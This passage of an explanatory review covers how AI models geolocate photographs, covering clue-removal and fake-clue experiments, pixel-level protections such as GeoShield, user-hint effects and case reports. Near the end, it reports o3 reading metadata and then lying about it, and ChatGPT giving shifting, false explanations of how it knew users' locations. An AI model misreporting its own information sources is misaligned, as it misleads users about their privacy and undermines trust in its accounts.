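Lee and colleagues use the random masks as a reference but do not rank the clues by importance, because the masks varied in how much they covered and how accurately they followed the objects. A safer conclusion is that no single type of clue was decisive for this version of the model. It gave the same answer for 92% of the pictures after all the detected vegetation was removed.

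The low figure for text is weak evidence about chatbots. The eight areas share a language and road rules, and CLIP shrinks every picture to 224 by 224 pixels, which would make most street signs illegible. A model that can read a phone code could lose much more accuracy when text is removed.

Lee and colleagues also cut the pictures into small blocks and shuffled them, which keeps most of the colours and textures but destroys the layout. With the smallest blocks, the versions with a retrained encoder changed 43% to 46% of their answers, compared with 11% to 15% for the versions with the original encoder. The arrangement of road, buildings and trees may therefore be a clue in itself. But shuffling also cut CLIP's accuracy at recognising ordinary objects by 62%, so part of the effect has nothing to do with geography. When the pictures were heavily blurred, the most accurate version still chose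 the right area for 45.2% of them, down from 82.1%.

These results may not carry over to unfamiliar streets. More than half of the test pictures were taken at the same coordinates as a training picture, with the camera facing another way, so the retrained models may have memorized particular locations.

### Misleading landmarks and false signs

Removing a misleading clue can also make a model more accurate. In the pictures Zhou and colleagues selected for *HoloGeo*, a single lookalike landmark could outweigh the rest of the scene.

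The reverse experiment adds false evidence to an ordinary photograph. *Not Where You Think* does this with 525 outdoor photographs, excluding famous landmarks and anything that gave the location away directly. The researchers edited the photographs in four ways and asked GPT-5-mini to locate each version using web search.

| Version of the photographs | Within 1 km | Within 25 km | Within 200 km |
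|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.0% | 48.4% | 66.9% |
| Faint watermark naming a false place | 15.6% | 43.6% | 60.2% |
| Revealing clues removed | 10.9% | 44.0% | 63.1% |
| Whole picture altered by an image generator | 9.5% | 33.9% | 47.8% |
| A few clues replaced to suit a false place | 2.5% | 9.1% | 15.8% |

The watermark alone had little effect. It changed the brightness of the picture by at most 8 levels, which is hard to see, so GPT-5-mini may have missed it in many of the photographs. In others, the model may have relied more on the rest of the scene. The watermark still reduced accuracy within 25 km about as much as removing the clues did.

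The last row covers a method called GeoShift. A model first lists what should stay the same in the photograph, such as the climate, terrain and density of buildings, and picks a distant place that shares these features. It then plans a few local edits that all point to that place, and an image editor carries them out. In a photograph of a sailing ship in San Diego, GeoShift renamed the ship, changed "BERKELEY" to "SYDNEY" and "California" to "Australia" on the signs, swapped the American flag for an Australian one, and added a faint watermark. The model asked to locate the edited picture chose Sydney.

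Replacing clues worked much better than removing them, as the odds account of clues would predict. Suppose a sign favours the true town by 30 to 1 and everything else in the picture favours it by 5 to 1 (invented numbers). Removing the sign leaves odds of 5 to 1 for the true town, so the model still gets it right. Replacing it with a false sign that favours another town by 30 to 1 makes the odds 6 to 1 against the true town.

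When GeoShift successfully disguised a photograph that GPT-5-mini or Gemini 3 Flash would otherwise have placed precisely, it had always altered signs, and in 68.9% of cases it had changed the language or script. But it usually changed several things at once, so the test can't show the effect of a false sign alone. It does show that text strongly influences the models when the rest of the scene agrees with it. In 65% of the cases where GeoShift failed, the model identified conflicting clues in its reasoning text and rejected the false ones.

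### Changes that people can barely see

Some protective methods leave every sign and tree in place and alter the pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. These alterations change the numbers the image encoder produces.

*GeoShield* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2025) has GPT-4o describe the picture without mentioning anything geographic. Three versions of CLIP turn both the picture and the description into lists of numbers. Subtracting the description's numbers from the picture's leaves a remainder that roughly represents the geographic content. A program then adjusts the pixels over 200 steps, moving the picture's numbers away from this remainder and towards the description's. It also looks for objects that might reveal the place and moves the picture's numbers away from those. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

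The method doesn't have access to the internals of commercial models, so it relies on their encoders responding much as CLIP does. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, argue that plain CLIP is a poor stand-in because it isn't built around geography. They instead use GeoCLIP, which links pictures to coordinates, and alter the picture inside a diffusion model, an image generator that builds a picture by removing noise step by step. At each step, they adjust the picture so that GeoCLIP associates it more strongly with a chosen false location.

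Wang and colleagues also retested GeoShield. They used photographs of people in private spaces from the Californian collection that Luo and colleagues built.

| Method | Pictures | Model | Within 1 km before | Within 1 km after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeoShield, original test | Street View | GPT-4o | 7.3% | 1.1% |
| GeoShield, original test | Street View | Gemini 2.5 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| GeoShield, retest | Private spaces | GPT-5 | 19.1% | 10.0% |
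| GeoShield, retest | Private spaces | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 17.1% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Private spaces | GPT-5 | 19.1% | 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Private spaces | Claude Opus 4.5 | 19.4% | 2.3% |
| Wang and colleagues' method | Private spaces | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 3.0% |

GeoShield was much weaker against the newer models. The pictures also differed, so the models' age may not fully explain the drop, but a method that depends on resemblance to an old encoder could easily become less effective as encoders change. Only its developers have tested the newer method.

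It also hides the exact spot far better than the region. GPT-5 still placed 33.2% of the altered photographs within 25 km of where they were taken, down from 59.3%, and 73.8% within 200 km, down from 89.3%. An attacker may also be able to undo some of the change. After the researchers ran a program that removes such patterns from pictures, Claude Opus 4.5 placed 13.3% of a smaller set within 1 km, up from none.

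These results are limited evidence about which clues the model uses. In the GeoShield test, random noise barely lowered GPT-4o's accuracy (from 7.3% to 6.9%), so the targeted changes did more than degrade the image. But a person would still see the same street sign in the altered photograph, and the fall in accuracy doesn't show whether the model could no longer use the sign, the trees or the general look of the place. The changes may also affect more than the model's sense of location. Liu and colleagues compared descriptions that a VLM called LLaVA wrote before and after protection. The overlap in wording between the two was 0.39 on a scale where 1 means identical, compared with 0.62 for the mildest rival method.

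### What repainting leaves behind

VeilLens, the system that Jin and colleagues built, edits clues that people can see. GPT-5 lists the details that might reveal the location, other programs find and outline them in the picture, and an image generator paints something neutral over each. GPT-5 then examines the result and looks for clues that it missed. On the dashcam pictures, the effect was much larger than that of blurring the text:

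| Model | Within 0.5 km before | Within 0.5 km after | Within 10 km before | Within 10 km after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.2% | 14.6% | 74.4% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.6% | 14.4% | 70.4% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.8% | 8.2% | 46.4% | 21.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.4% | 1.2% | 39.8% | 11.0% |

Some of the fall may come from the repainting itself, and the random-pixel test suggests that this could matter. The comparison methods can't rule it out because none of them repainted random areas of the same size. On 200 more varied street pictures from around the world, VeilLens cut Gemini 3 Flash's share of guesses within 0.5 km from 14.5% to 4.5%.

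Repeated editing shows how much a first pass leaves behind. On 100 of the pictures, Jin and colleagues ran three rounds, each aimed at clues that had survived the one before:

| Round | Within 1 km | Within 10 km |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 29% | 52% |
| After one round | 13% | 29% |
| After two rounds | 8% | 19% |
| After three rounds | 5% | 15% |

The first round of repainting covered the most obvious clues and had the largest effect. Almost a third of the pictures could still be placed within 10 km, and two more rounds only halved that share. In the pictures that needed the most repainting, the remaining evidence was spread over whole house fronts, shop fronts and the layout of the road, so removing it would mean replacing much of the scene.

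*Not Where You Think* has a similar finding. Photographs for which GeoShift moved the model's guess by more than 200 km had received 1.94 generated edits on average, compared with 2.22 for photographs that the model still placed within 1 km. The photographs in the second group presumably had more revealing details to begin with, so GeoShift planned more edits and still missed some. In 35% of the failures, a distinctive combination of details revealed the location even though the photograph contained no famous landmark.

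A model can locate a photograph by combining clues that are too weak on their own. One photograph in the same study shows a shopping street with a Sephora, a jeweller called Blue Nile and a restaurant called Pinstripes. All three are chains, so any one name would fit many American towns. The model searched for a place with all three and correctly identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas. Hiding one name would still leave the other two, along with the style of the buildings and the street lamps.

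Broader clues are even harder to hide. Wang and colleagues repainted houses, trees and plants in photographs from California to disguise the state or country. GPT-5 still named the right country for 80.0% of the edited photographs and the right state for 73.3%.

Some methods change the picture more than others. VeilLens changed 19.7% of the pixels on average, and in a small study by its developers, people preferred the protected version in 106 of 150 choices. When Gemini 3 Flash planned the edits, GeoShift altered about three details per photograph, and the results had a similarity to the originals of 0.979 out of 1. With a smaller model that runs on the user's own computer, the similarity fell to 0.885 and the protection was weaker, with GPT-5-mini placing 5.5% of the photographs within 1 km, compared with 2.5% for the edits planned by Gemini 3 Flash. Three raters gave Wang and colleagues'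 nearly invisible changes more than 4.85 out of 5 for naturalness, but each picture took about two minutes to process on a powerful graphics card.

Such scores don't measure every drawback of an edit. A holiday photograph from San Diego with a sign edited to read "SYDNEY" may look natural, but it is false, and friends who know the harbour will notice. Painting over the lighthouse at Chania would protect the location, but only by removing what the couple wanted to show.

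The protection also depends on the model, so a photograph that seems safe when its owner tests it on one model may not be safe from a better one. Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 14.6% of the edited VeilLens pictures within 0.5 km, which is more than GPT-5.2 did with the unedited originals (11.4%).

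## Experiments on what the user tells the model

People who ask a chatbot about a photograph often add what they already know, such as "I took this near the station". Such a remark, called a location hint, makes the answer harder to interpret. If the couple from Leeds mention a harbour in Crete and the model answers "Chania", the answer could come from the lighthouse, their words or both. The experiments in the previous section altered the photograph, in some cases by writing a false place name into it. Other researchers keep the photograph the same and change what the user says about it.

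Following a user's hint can be reasonable. *BASIL* (2025), which is about language models that agree too readily with their users, starts from the premise that a rational agent should treat a user's opinion as evidence. Under Bayes' rule, a hint has a likelihood ratio, like any other clue. If a hint favours one of two neighbourhoods by 3 to 1, the model should choose that neighbourhood when the picture fits both equally well, but not when the picture favours the other by 10 to 1.

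A hint should matter most when the picture reveals little, and models behave roughly this way. In *Beyond Modality Preference* (2026), researchers gave a Qwen3 model pictures with text that contradicted them. As they blurred the pictures, the model switched sharply from the picture's answer to the text's. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, found that degrading a picture also made eleven open models more likely to answer based on prior expectations. However, in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026), the preference for text or picture changed with the dataset and even with the order of the inputs, so it isn't a stable trait of a model.

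### The same photograph with different hints

Zhang and Wang (2026) tested location hints directly in *GeoContext*. They chose 109 sites in 30 cities, avoiding the most famous landmarks, and used 159 street-level photographs from Mapillary, a volunteer-built collection. For each site, they gathered places up to 6 km away that a user might mention. A language model that never saw the photographs rated how often people would use each place to describe where they are. This rating differs from fame, since a museum of curiosities can have many Wikipedia readers even if nobody uses it to give directions.

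Each site had up to 18 places as hints, spread over three distance ranges and three levels of common use. Every request began with "I took this photo near" followed by one of these places. The model had to name a city, an area and a building, and could not answer "unknown". Software converted the answer to coordinates, and an answer counted as correct if it was within 1 km of the site and more specific than a city.

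Five models took part: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two sizes of Qwen3-VL. In 24.6% of their answers, they gave the hinted place itself as the area or building. This rate hardly depended on the hint:

| Hint | Answers that repeated it |
|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km away | 27.4% |
| 1.5–3 km away | 22.1% |
| 3–6 km away | 24.6% |
| Place people often use for directions | 24.4% |
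| Place people sometimes use | 25.8% |
| Place people rarely use | 22.9% |

Moving the hint from 0.5 km to 6 km away made the typical error 2.8 times as large.

A model can't tell from a place's name how far away the user was standing, so it can discount a distant hint only if it recognises something in the picture. It can more easily judge from the name how commonly people use the place for directions, and Zhang and Wang count it as a failure that the models ignored this. That is debatable, because someone who says they are near an obscure museum is probably very close to it. Few people would mention it from across the city, so an obscure hint may deserve more weight in real conversations. The experiment also included obscure places 3 to 6 km away, which a real user would seldom describe as "near".

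### Error compared with the distance of the hint

To measure how far a hint pulled the answer, the researchers divided one distance by another:

ratio = distance from the site to the answer ÷ distance from the site to the hint

Suppose a user photographs a street corner and mentions a museum 3 km away.

| The model's answer | Error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The museum | 3 km | 1.00 |
| A square 1.3 km from the corner | 1.3 km | 0.43 |
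| A shop 700 metres from the corner | 0.7 km | 0.23 |
| A park 4.5 km from the corner | 4.5 km | 1.50 |

Zhang and Wang called a site "legible" if at least half of the models' answers were correct without any hint, and "illegible" otherwise. There were 44 legible sites and 65 illegible ones. The labels describe difficulty, so a sharp picture of an ordinary street could count as illegible.

| Distance of the hint | Median ratio, illegible sites | Median ratio, legible sites |
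|---|---|---|
| 0.5–1.5 km | 1.00 | 0.69 |
| 1.5–3 km | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| 3–6 km | 0.90 | 0.24 |

At legible sites, the typical error rose from 0.54 km in the nearest band to 0.99 km in the farthest. The ratio fell because the distance of the hint rose much faster than the error.

Only 29.6% of answers at illegible sites repeated the hint (compared with 18.6% at legible ones), so the researchers go too far in interpreting the ratio of 1.00 as meaning that the answer is the hint. The median ratio would also be 1.00 if three answers in ten repeated the hint, three landed closer to the site than the hint, and four landed farther away. Some of the other answers may have named a place right beside the hint, which would not count as repeating it, but we can't tell how many from the median.

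A true hint can also make a model less accurate. At legible sites, Gemini 3.6 Flash was right 8.4 percentage points less often with hints 0.5 to 1.5 km away than with no hint. Of the five models, only Gemini still showed a loss when the researchers sorted the sites with half of the no-hint answers and took the baseline from the other half. Three models had seemed to do worse when the researchers used the same answers for both steps, because lucky guesses both moved sites into the legible group and raised the baseline.

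That result covers only the nearest hints, which inflate the models' accuracy because repeating a hint less than 1 km away counts as a correct answer. Accuracy at legible sites was 14 to 31 points lower with hints 3 to 6 km away than with the nearest ones. Together with the corrected baselines, this suggests that all five models did very roughly 9 to 23 points worse with a distant hint than with none.

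### A warning and a checklist

Zhang and Wang then tried adding a warning that the user's location might be inaccurate and that the model should rely mainly on the picture. The rate at which models repeated the hint fell from 29.4% to 21.0% at illegible sites and from 18.7% to 12.6% at legible ones. But accuracy improved only at the legible sites, from 55.2% to 59.2%. At the illegible sites it went from 22.6% to 23.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Ignoring the hint doesn't help a model that can't get a better answer from the picture. The warning also made answers slightly vaguer, cutting the share that identified a building from 27.9% to 24.7%.

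The second remedy was a checklist that three of the models had to fill in before answering. They recorded what they saw under five headings, which were infrastructure, vegetation, architecture, script, and terrain and similar features. Accuracy stayed at 22.2% at illegible sites and rose from 51.2% to 52.2% at legible ones, a difference that could again be due to chance. The models did fill in the checklist, writing "not visible" in 7% of the spaces.

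This is weak evidence against checklists in general. The test covered only 18 sites, and the models were told to report the type of script but not what the text said. A checklist that included shop names and street signs might do better.

Still, more reasoning has had limited benefits elsewhere. When Qian and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of three OpenAI models from low to medium, scores on their harder pictures rose by a relative 14.0% for Bilibili and 5.9% for YouTube. Going from medium to high didn't improve scores further on average. In a separate test, they gave models one to three written clues that volunteers had checked. Scores generally rose with the number of clues, although GPT-4o's fell.

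### Captions that name the place

KoreaGEO, the benchmark introduced in *AI Knows Where You Are*, includes captions that are much more revealing than GeoContext's deliberately imprecise hints. Wang, Shao and Kim gave each of 1,080 street views of South Korea two captions in the style of social media posts. One described the mood of the place without naming it, and the other had to include its name or address. OpenAI's o3 wrote the captions, and native speakers mistook 63% of a sample for human writing.

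The table shows the share of pictures that some of the ten models placed within 1 km and 20 km:

| Model | Picture only | With vague caption | With caption naming the place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.9% / 42.2% | 16.6% / 46.5% | 56.5% / 98.0% |
| o3 | 9.9% / 38.2% | 13.9% / 44.6% | 46.5% / 96.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% / 37.7% | 5.8% / 38.6% | 46.2% / 95.9% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 3.0% / 28.1% | 2.0% / 29.4% | 15.6% / 82.7% |

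Vague captions raised accuracy within 1 km for four of the ten models and lowered it for six. The researchers suspect that a phrase like "a convenience store near a subway" leads a model to match irrelevant details in the picture.

The captions that named the place greatly improved accuracy, but Gemini still missed by over 1 km on more than 40% of the pictures. The models had to supply coordinates, so even with the correct name, a model could give the wrong coordinates for it.

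No condition used the caption alone, so the results can't show how much the picture added once the models had the place's name. The instructions gave the country, South Korea, in the first two conditions but not in the third, so the figures probably understate the benefit of the name.

Such a caption can reveal far more private information than the picture does. But as a test of image geolocation, the third condition gives a model full credit for repeating what it was told. Qian and colleagues avoid this in their own benchmark, where a model given a hint that a picture is from China earns credit only for getting the province and anything more precise right.

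### Checking a claimed location

A user can also name a place and ask whether a photograph was taken there, as a delivery company might with a driver's picture of a drop-off. In the second GeoContext task, a model was given a photograph and a place name, and had to decide whether the camera had been within 150 metres of that place. Zhang and Wang chose this tolerance because it is about the distance at which delivery and ride-hailing platforms treat an arrival as complete. The false claims named places from 150 metres to 6 km away.

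The share of correct answers is a poor measure for this task, because a model that rejects everything gets every false claim right. The researchers instead used d-prime (d′), a measure of how well someone can tell two cases apart:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of true claims that the model accepts, and F is the share of false claims that it accepts. z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve's area to its left. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is about 0.84. A model that accepts 80% of true claims and 50% of false ones therefore has a d′ of about 0.84. If it accepts both equally often, d′ is 0.

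A stricter model that accepts 50% of true claims and 20% of false ones also has a d′ of 0.84, because z(0.2) is −0.84. If 90% of the claims are false, the first model is right 53% of the time and the second 77%, although they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones.

By convention, a d′ of 1 marks usable discrimination. Accepting 69% of true claims and 31% of false ones would just about reach it.

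| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′, false place 150–300 m away | d′, false place 3–6 km away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.68 | 2.36 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.32 | 1.95 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.51 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.24 | 1.07 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.22 | 0.82 |

No model reached a d′ of 1 in the nearest band, the one that matters if a driver stops one street away. Gemini came closest, but judging by its scores, it accepted about four in five of the false claims in that band. It did much better at 300 metres and above, with a d′ of at least 1.61.

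The models mostly used the pictures to judge the claims. When the researchers swapped in a photograph from another continent, the models accepted only 5.0% of the claims. Haiku 4.5 was the exception, at 18.1%. With a plain grey image, the models accepted none.

Some of the difficulty may come from the task's setup. The models received only a place's name, so they had to remember where it was as well as recognise the scene. A company could also supply the city, the address, a map and earlier photographs of the address. There is no human comparison, so it's unclear how well a person could judge 150 metres from a single picture.

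### Confidence in wrong answers

The models reported high confidence in most of these mistakes. Each answer came with a confidence from 0 to 1, and 83.8% of the false acceptances had a confidence of 0.8 or more. The median was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones. A company that had a person check every acceptance below 0.8 would therefore still miss most of the false ones.

Opus 5 gave a confidence of 0.8 or more to only 9.8% of its false acceptances, so a threshold of 0.8 would catch most of them. The share was over 97% for Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B, and 100% for Qwen3-VL-8B.

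Stated confidence seems more reliable for broader questions. Wasi and colleagues measured the average gap between models' confidence and how often they were right. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 2.1 percentage points for continents and 5.4 for countries. For Llama 3.2 90B, it was 9.8 and 14.2. All four models they tested had a larger gap for countries, and all tended to be overconfident. So a model that is well calibrated on countries could still be badly overconfident about streets.

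It is also unclear what a model's stated confidence number reflects. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL-8B by varying parts of the reasoning that came before the number. In roughly 64% to 73% of cases, the model's confidence in what it saw hardly changed. The wording of an answer can be just as unhelpful. CJR reports that in the Tow Center's test of press photographs, chatbots were sometimes confident when wrong and hesitant when right.

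### When the answer repeats the user's guess

The GeoContext figures suggest that when a user tells a model their guess about a location, the model's agreement is weak evidence that the guess is right. If a user writes "I took this near the old market" and the model answers "the old market", the user may naturally feel that a second observer has confirmed it. This is an inference, since neither GeoContext nor KoreaGEO tested how users react.

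Bayes' rule gives a rough limit on how much a model's agreement should raise a user's confidence. In GeoContext, the hinted place was always wrong, but the models repeated it 24.6% of the time. Even if a model always agreed with users who were right, its agreement would multiply the odds that a user is right by at most 1 ÷ 0.246, or about 4. A user who was 50% sure should then be at most 80% sure. For Qwen3-VL-8B at illegible sites, where it repeated the hint 51.1% of the time, the limit is about 66%. However, the models had to name a place. A chatbot that can say "I don't know" might repeat hints less often, which would make its agreement stronger evidence.

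The closest evidence about users comes from a number puzzle. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, asked 557 people to discover the rule behind the sequence 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Participants told a chatbot their guess and received another sequence that fitted the true rule. If someone guessed "increases by 2", an agreeable chatbot might offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the true rule.

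With an ordinary chatbot, 5.9% of participants found the rule, and their average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. With random even numbers, 29.5% found it, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points because the numbers repeatedly contradicted their guesses. The puzzle was abstract and low-stakes, so people may treat a photograph from their own holiday differently. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also reaches a more reassuring conclusion about getting confirmation from agreeable AI.

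A user who wants an independent answer can ask about the photograph in a new conversation, without the hint. The answer will often be worse. At illegible sites, Qwen3-VL-235B was right 7.9% of the time without a hint and 17.7% with one. But if the model names the old market when the user hasn't mentioned it, that is much stronger evidence that the photograph was taken there.

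## Case reports of chatbots naming a place

When OpenAI released its o3 and o4-mini models in April 2025, many people saw for the first time a chatbot name a place they had not mentioned. Both models could search the web, and could crop, rotate and enlarge parts of a picture while reasoning about it. Ukrainska Pravda's *ChatGPT's new image processing feature sparks viral "reverse location search" trend*, which draws on a TechCrunch report, describes X users uploading restaurant menus and finding that o3 was good at naming cities, landmarks and even particular bars.

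People were often both delighted and alarmed. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, likened the experience to an episode of the crime series *CSI*, but warned anyone with safety worries that even a bland photo could give away their location. TechRadar's *You can't hide from ChatGPT* called location guessing a fun game to play with friends, but pointed out that an employer or the authorities could use it too.

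PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* describes a test on eight photographs by the site's staff. Given a view over a hillside district of Medellín, Colombia, ChatGPT named the city and asked whether the user had taken the picture from a cable car. The photographer had, and found it "scary" that ChatGPT knew. The height and angle of the view were enough to suggest a cable car, and ChatGPT had asked about it rather than stated it as fact.

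PetaPixel counted five of the eight answers as correct. The five include one that named the wrong garden in Athens, a mile from the right spot, but not one in Prague that was a 12-minute walk off. Six of the eight had the right city or town.

In a statement to TechCrunch, reproduced by PetaPixel, OpenAI said the new models were useful for accessibility, research and emergency response. It said it had trained them to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, added safeguards against identifying private individuals, and acted against abuse. It did not say whether where a photograph was taken counts as private information.

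### Clues in the file

It is hard to tell from a correct guess how the model made it. The journalist Kelsey Piper gave o3 a picture of a beach, and it correctly identified Marina State Beach in Monterey, California. Its stated reasons included tan sand and an overcast sky, which fit many beaches. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, commenters suspected that o3 had instead used hidden metadata, memories of earlier chats or Piper's IP address.

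A file name that reveals the location is easier to overlook. TechRadar's writer downloaded a picture of Praia de Santa Monica, a beach in Cape Verde, and o3 suggested that beach within 24 seconds, with low to moderate stated confidence. Its output listed the colour of the water, the sand, the surf and a haze like dust blown from Africa as clues. The writer noticed only afterwards that the file name included information about the location. The model may not have used the file name, but the visual clues don't explain how it chose the right beach, since its output also included the caveat that beaches from the Canary Islands to the Caribbean could look almost identical.

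The writer then switched to screenshots. o3 spent several minutes on a bookshop without identifying it, and it placed a resort in Antigua on the wrong side of the island. For a selfie with an artificially blurred background, it answered midtown Manhattan. In a screenshot of the same shot without the blur, it read the name "Cipriani" on a sign and found the exact spot on East 42nd Street. The account and the network were presumably the same both times, so the extra precision probably came from the sign.

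Willison tested o3 with a photograph of an ordinary house, a white fence and some hills, taken from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. In its reasoning text, o3 first wrote that it could not see the image and would rely on the metadata. It then described the house and the plants, and spent more than six minutes cropping and enlarging the picture. Its first guess was Cambria, about 200 miles away, and its second was the stretch of coast that includes El Granada.

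Willison argued that a model that had read the coordinates would not have put Cambria first. This is a better argument than anything in the reasoning text, since a model's written steps may not have produced its answer, but it applies only to this photograph. Willison also mentioned another user's report that o3 had run a program to read a picture's metadata and then lied about it.

Sam Patterson, a GeoGuessr player ranked just below the Champion Division, played five rounds against OpenAI's o3. The model named all five countries and twice came within a few hundred metres, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's o3 Model Beats Master-Level Geoguessr Player*. Willison notes in *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* that o3 won narrowly on points, although its guess was better in only two rounds. To test the effect of metadata, Patterson then gave o3 images with false GPS coordinates and reminded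 it to read them. One set pointed to suburban Bangkok, but o3 rejected it because the scene looked like coffee country in the Andes.

So the model could disregard metadata that plainly contradicted the picture. That doesn't show that it ignores correct metadata, which would agree with the picture. Coordinates for another coffee-growing town 200 km away would have been a harder test. If o3 had then named the false town, Patterson would have known it was relying on the metadata.

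### Network data and earlier chats

Willison later found that ChatGPT had given o3 the user's rough location during the El Granada test. That location was Half Moon Bay, the town next to El Granada. o3's second guess named both places, so the correct part of its answer may have come from the location data rather than the photograph.

Google's Gemini, shown the same photograph, was more explicit and referred to its "current location context" of El Granada. Willison then sent the picture to Gemini 2.5 Pro through the API, and it confidently named a restaurant patio in Cayucos, much further down the coast. This is close to an experiment that changes only the user's location, although the two versions of Gemini may have differed in other ways.

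Earlier conversations can have the same effect. Willison had to turn off ChatGPT's memory features before the test because the model would otherwise use information from previous chats.

A case from November 2024 involved no photograph. Willison (2024) typed only the word "weather" into ChatGPT's new search feature and received a forecast for Half Moon Bay, without having given it permission to use a location. According to OpenAI's help page, the company estimated a general location from the IP address and might share it with search providers. Even if the model doesn't receive the user's location directly, it can therefore pick it up from local search results, and the information then stays in the conversation.

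When Willison asked for the IP address of the device, ChatGPT gave the correct one and cited websites, even though those sites should have detected only the address of OpenAI's servers. He could not repeat the result and never found the cause. Another user, Dominik Peters, got ChatGPT to print an IP address, a time zone and a town near Paris, apparently from its hidden instructions.

### What companies say their assistants receive

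According to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026), the company estimates a user's general area from data such as the IP address, partly for security and partly to make responses more accurate. Users can also share a precise location from their device. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Enables Location Sharing For More Localized Near Me Results* quotes OpenAI's announcement of this feature, which is off until the user turns it on. According to an OpenAI help page, apps that people connect to ChatGPT may receive an IP address, a city and approximate coordinates.

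Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position*, quote a Google notice that lists "location info" among the data its Gemini apps collect from adults by default. *Location Data Collection*, ConductAtlas' third-party summary of Meta's privacy policy, reports that Meta uses IP addresses and network data to locate people even when they have switched off location services. Meta's help page for its AI app says that if people always allow location access, the app can use their phone's location while they wear Meta's smart glasses, even when the app is closed.

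People can use Anthropic's models through an intermediary, Duck.ai. DuckDuckGo's *What information does Duck.ai share with model providers?* lists the date, the user's time zone and the units of measurement used in the user's region. A time zone is a rough clue to location. The list covers only requests that go through Duck.ai, so it doesn't show what Anthropic's own Claude apps pass to the model.

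Most of these statements describe what a company collects. They mostly don't explain what information the model received in a particular conversation, which someone would need to know to understand why a chatbot named their town.

### When an assistant misdescribes its access

Asking a chatbot how it knew a location is not a reliable way to find out. In *How did ChatGPT determine my location?*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user reports that ChatGPT suggested buying a product five miles from their home, though they had told it only that they lived in the UK. ChatGPT first attributed this to earlier chats, but the user checked them and found nothing. It then denied having any such information and apologised for a mistake, but agreed that a mistake was extremely unlikely to land so close. When the user kept asking, it called the situation a paradox.

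A second user in the thread had a similar experience. ChatGPT first called it a coincidence, then said after more questions that its search tool could return results for the user's general region. The second explanation is the more plausible, and it matches OpenAI's help page. A third user was travelling while writing marketing copy for a client in Nashville, and one heading included the name of the city where the user was staying. ChatGPT called it a random shot in the dark.

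One forum member defended the denials, arguing that the application has the IP address and the model does not. That may be technically correct, but the users wanted to know whether the answer depended on their location, and it very probably did. A model may have no record of why a search returned results for a particular town, so any explanation it gives may be a guess.

Other assistants have disclosed location information more openly. Gemini mentioned its location context unprompted, and 80 Level's *Facebook's ChatGPT-Like AI Knows Your Location* describes an early version of Meta AI that readily revealed it had a developer's likely location.

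### The complaint about Meta AI

In September 2026, a Utah mother named Kalie Robins complained about Meta AI, and her complaint was widely shared. Robins had posted a video of herself and one of her two daughters singing in a car. *Mother Horrified When Meta's AI Scours Instagram and Facebook for Invasive Information* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Facebook then showed her a suggested question asking who the child was. When Robins clicked on it, Meta AI named both daughters. It seemed to have combined years of posts, mostly by grandparents and other relatives.

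The claim about location comes from Robins herself. According to Tech Times UK's *'Are You F***ing Kidding Me?'* (2026), Robins said that Meta AI then suggested the question "Where does Kalie Robins live?" and answered it by connecting old posts about previous homes with newer information. She said the video had no location attached. Tech Times UK does not report how precise the answer was.

Robins feared that the assistant would show other people where she lived. A Meta spokesperson told Yahoo Tech that the feature bases its responses on information the user can already see. If that is right, the assistant would answer a stranger using only posts the stranger could see, so the risk depends on how many of the family's posts were public. Meta acknowledged that Robins should not have received the prompts and said it had fixed the issue. Marketplace's *How a Meta AI prompt changed one mom’s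 approach to online privacy* (2026) reports that Meta also said it had "missed the mark".

According to Robins, Meta AI found the location by searching through posts, not by analyzing the video. Mireshghallah and Li treat these as separate privacy risks. A model can infer a fact from something that seems harmless, such as a photograph, or it can collect facts already scattered around the web. The user may not notice the difference, because in both cases an assistant names a place they never gave it. But the remedies differ, since painting over a street sign in a photograph doesn't stop an assistant from finding a grandmother's birthday post.

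### Separating the explanations

A user can rule out most of the alternative explanations by taking a screenshot of an old, unpublished photograph of somewhere far away, giving the file a neutral name, and uploading it in a new chat with the memory features off.

| Possible source of the answer | Reported example | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | o3 running a program to read it | A screenshot, which leaves the camera's data behind |
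| File name | The beach in Cape Verde | A neutral name |
| Earlier chats | ChatGPT before Willison turned off its memory | A new chat with memory off |
| IP address or tracking of the device | Gemini and El Granada | A place far from the user |
| A copy of the picture online | The beach picture, which came from a published article | An unpublished photograph |

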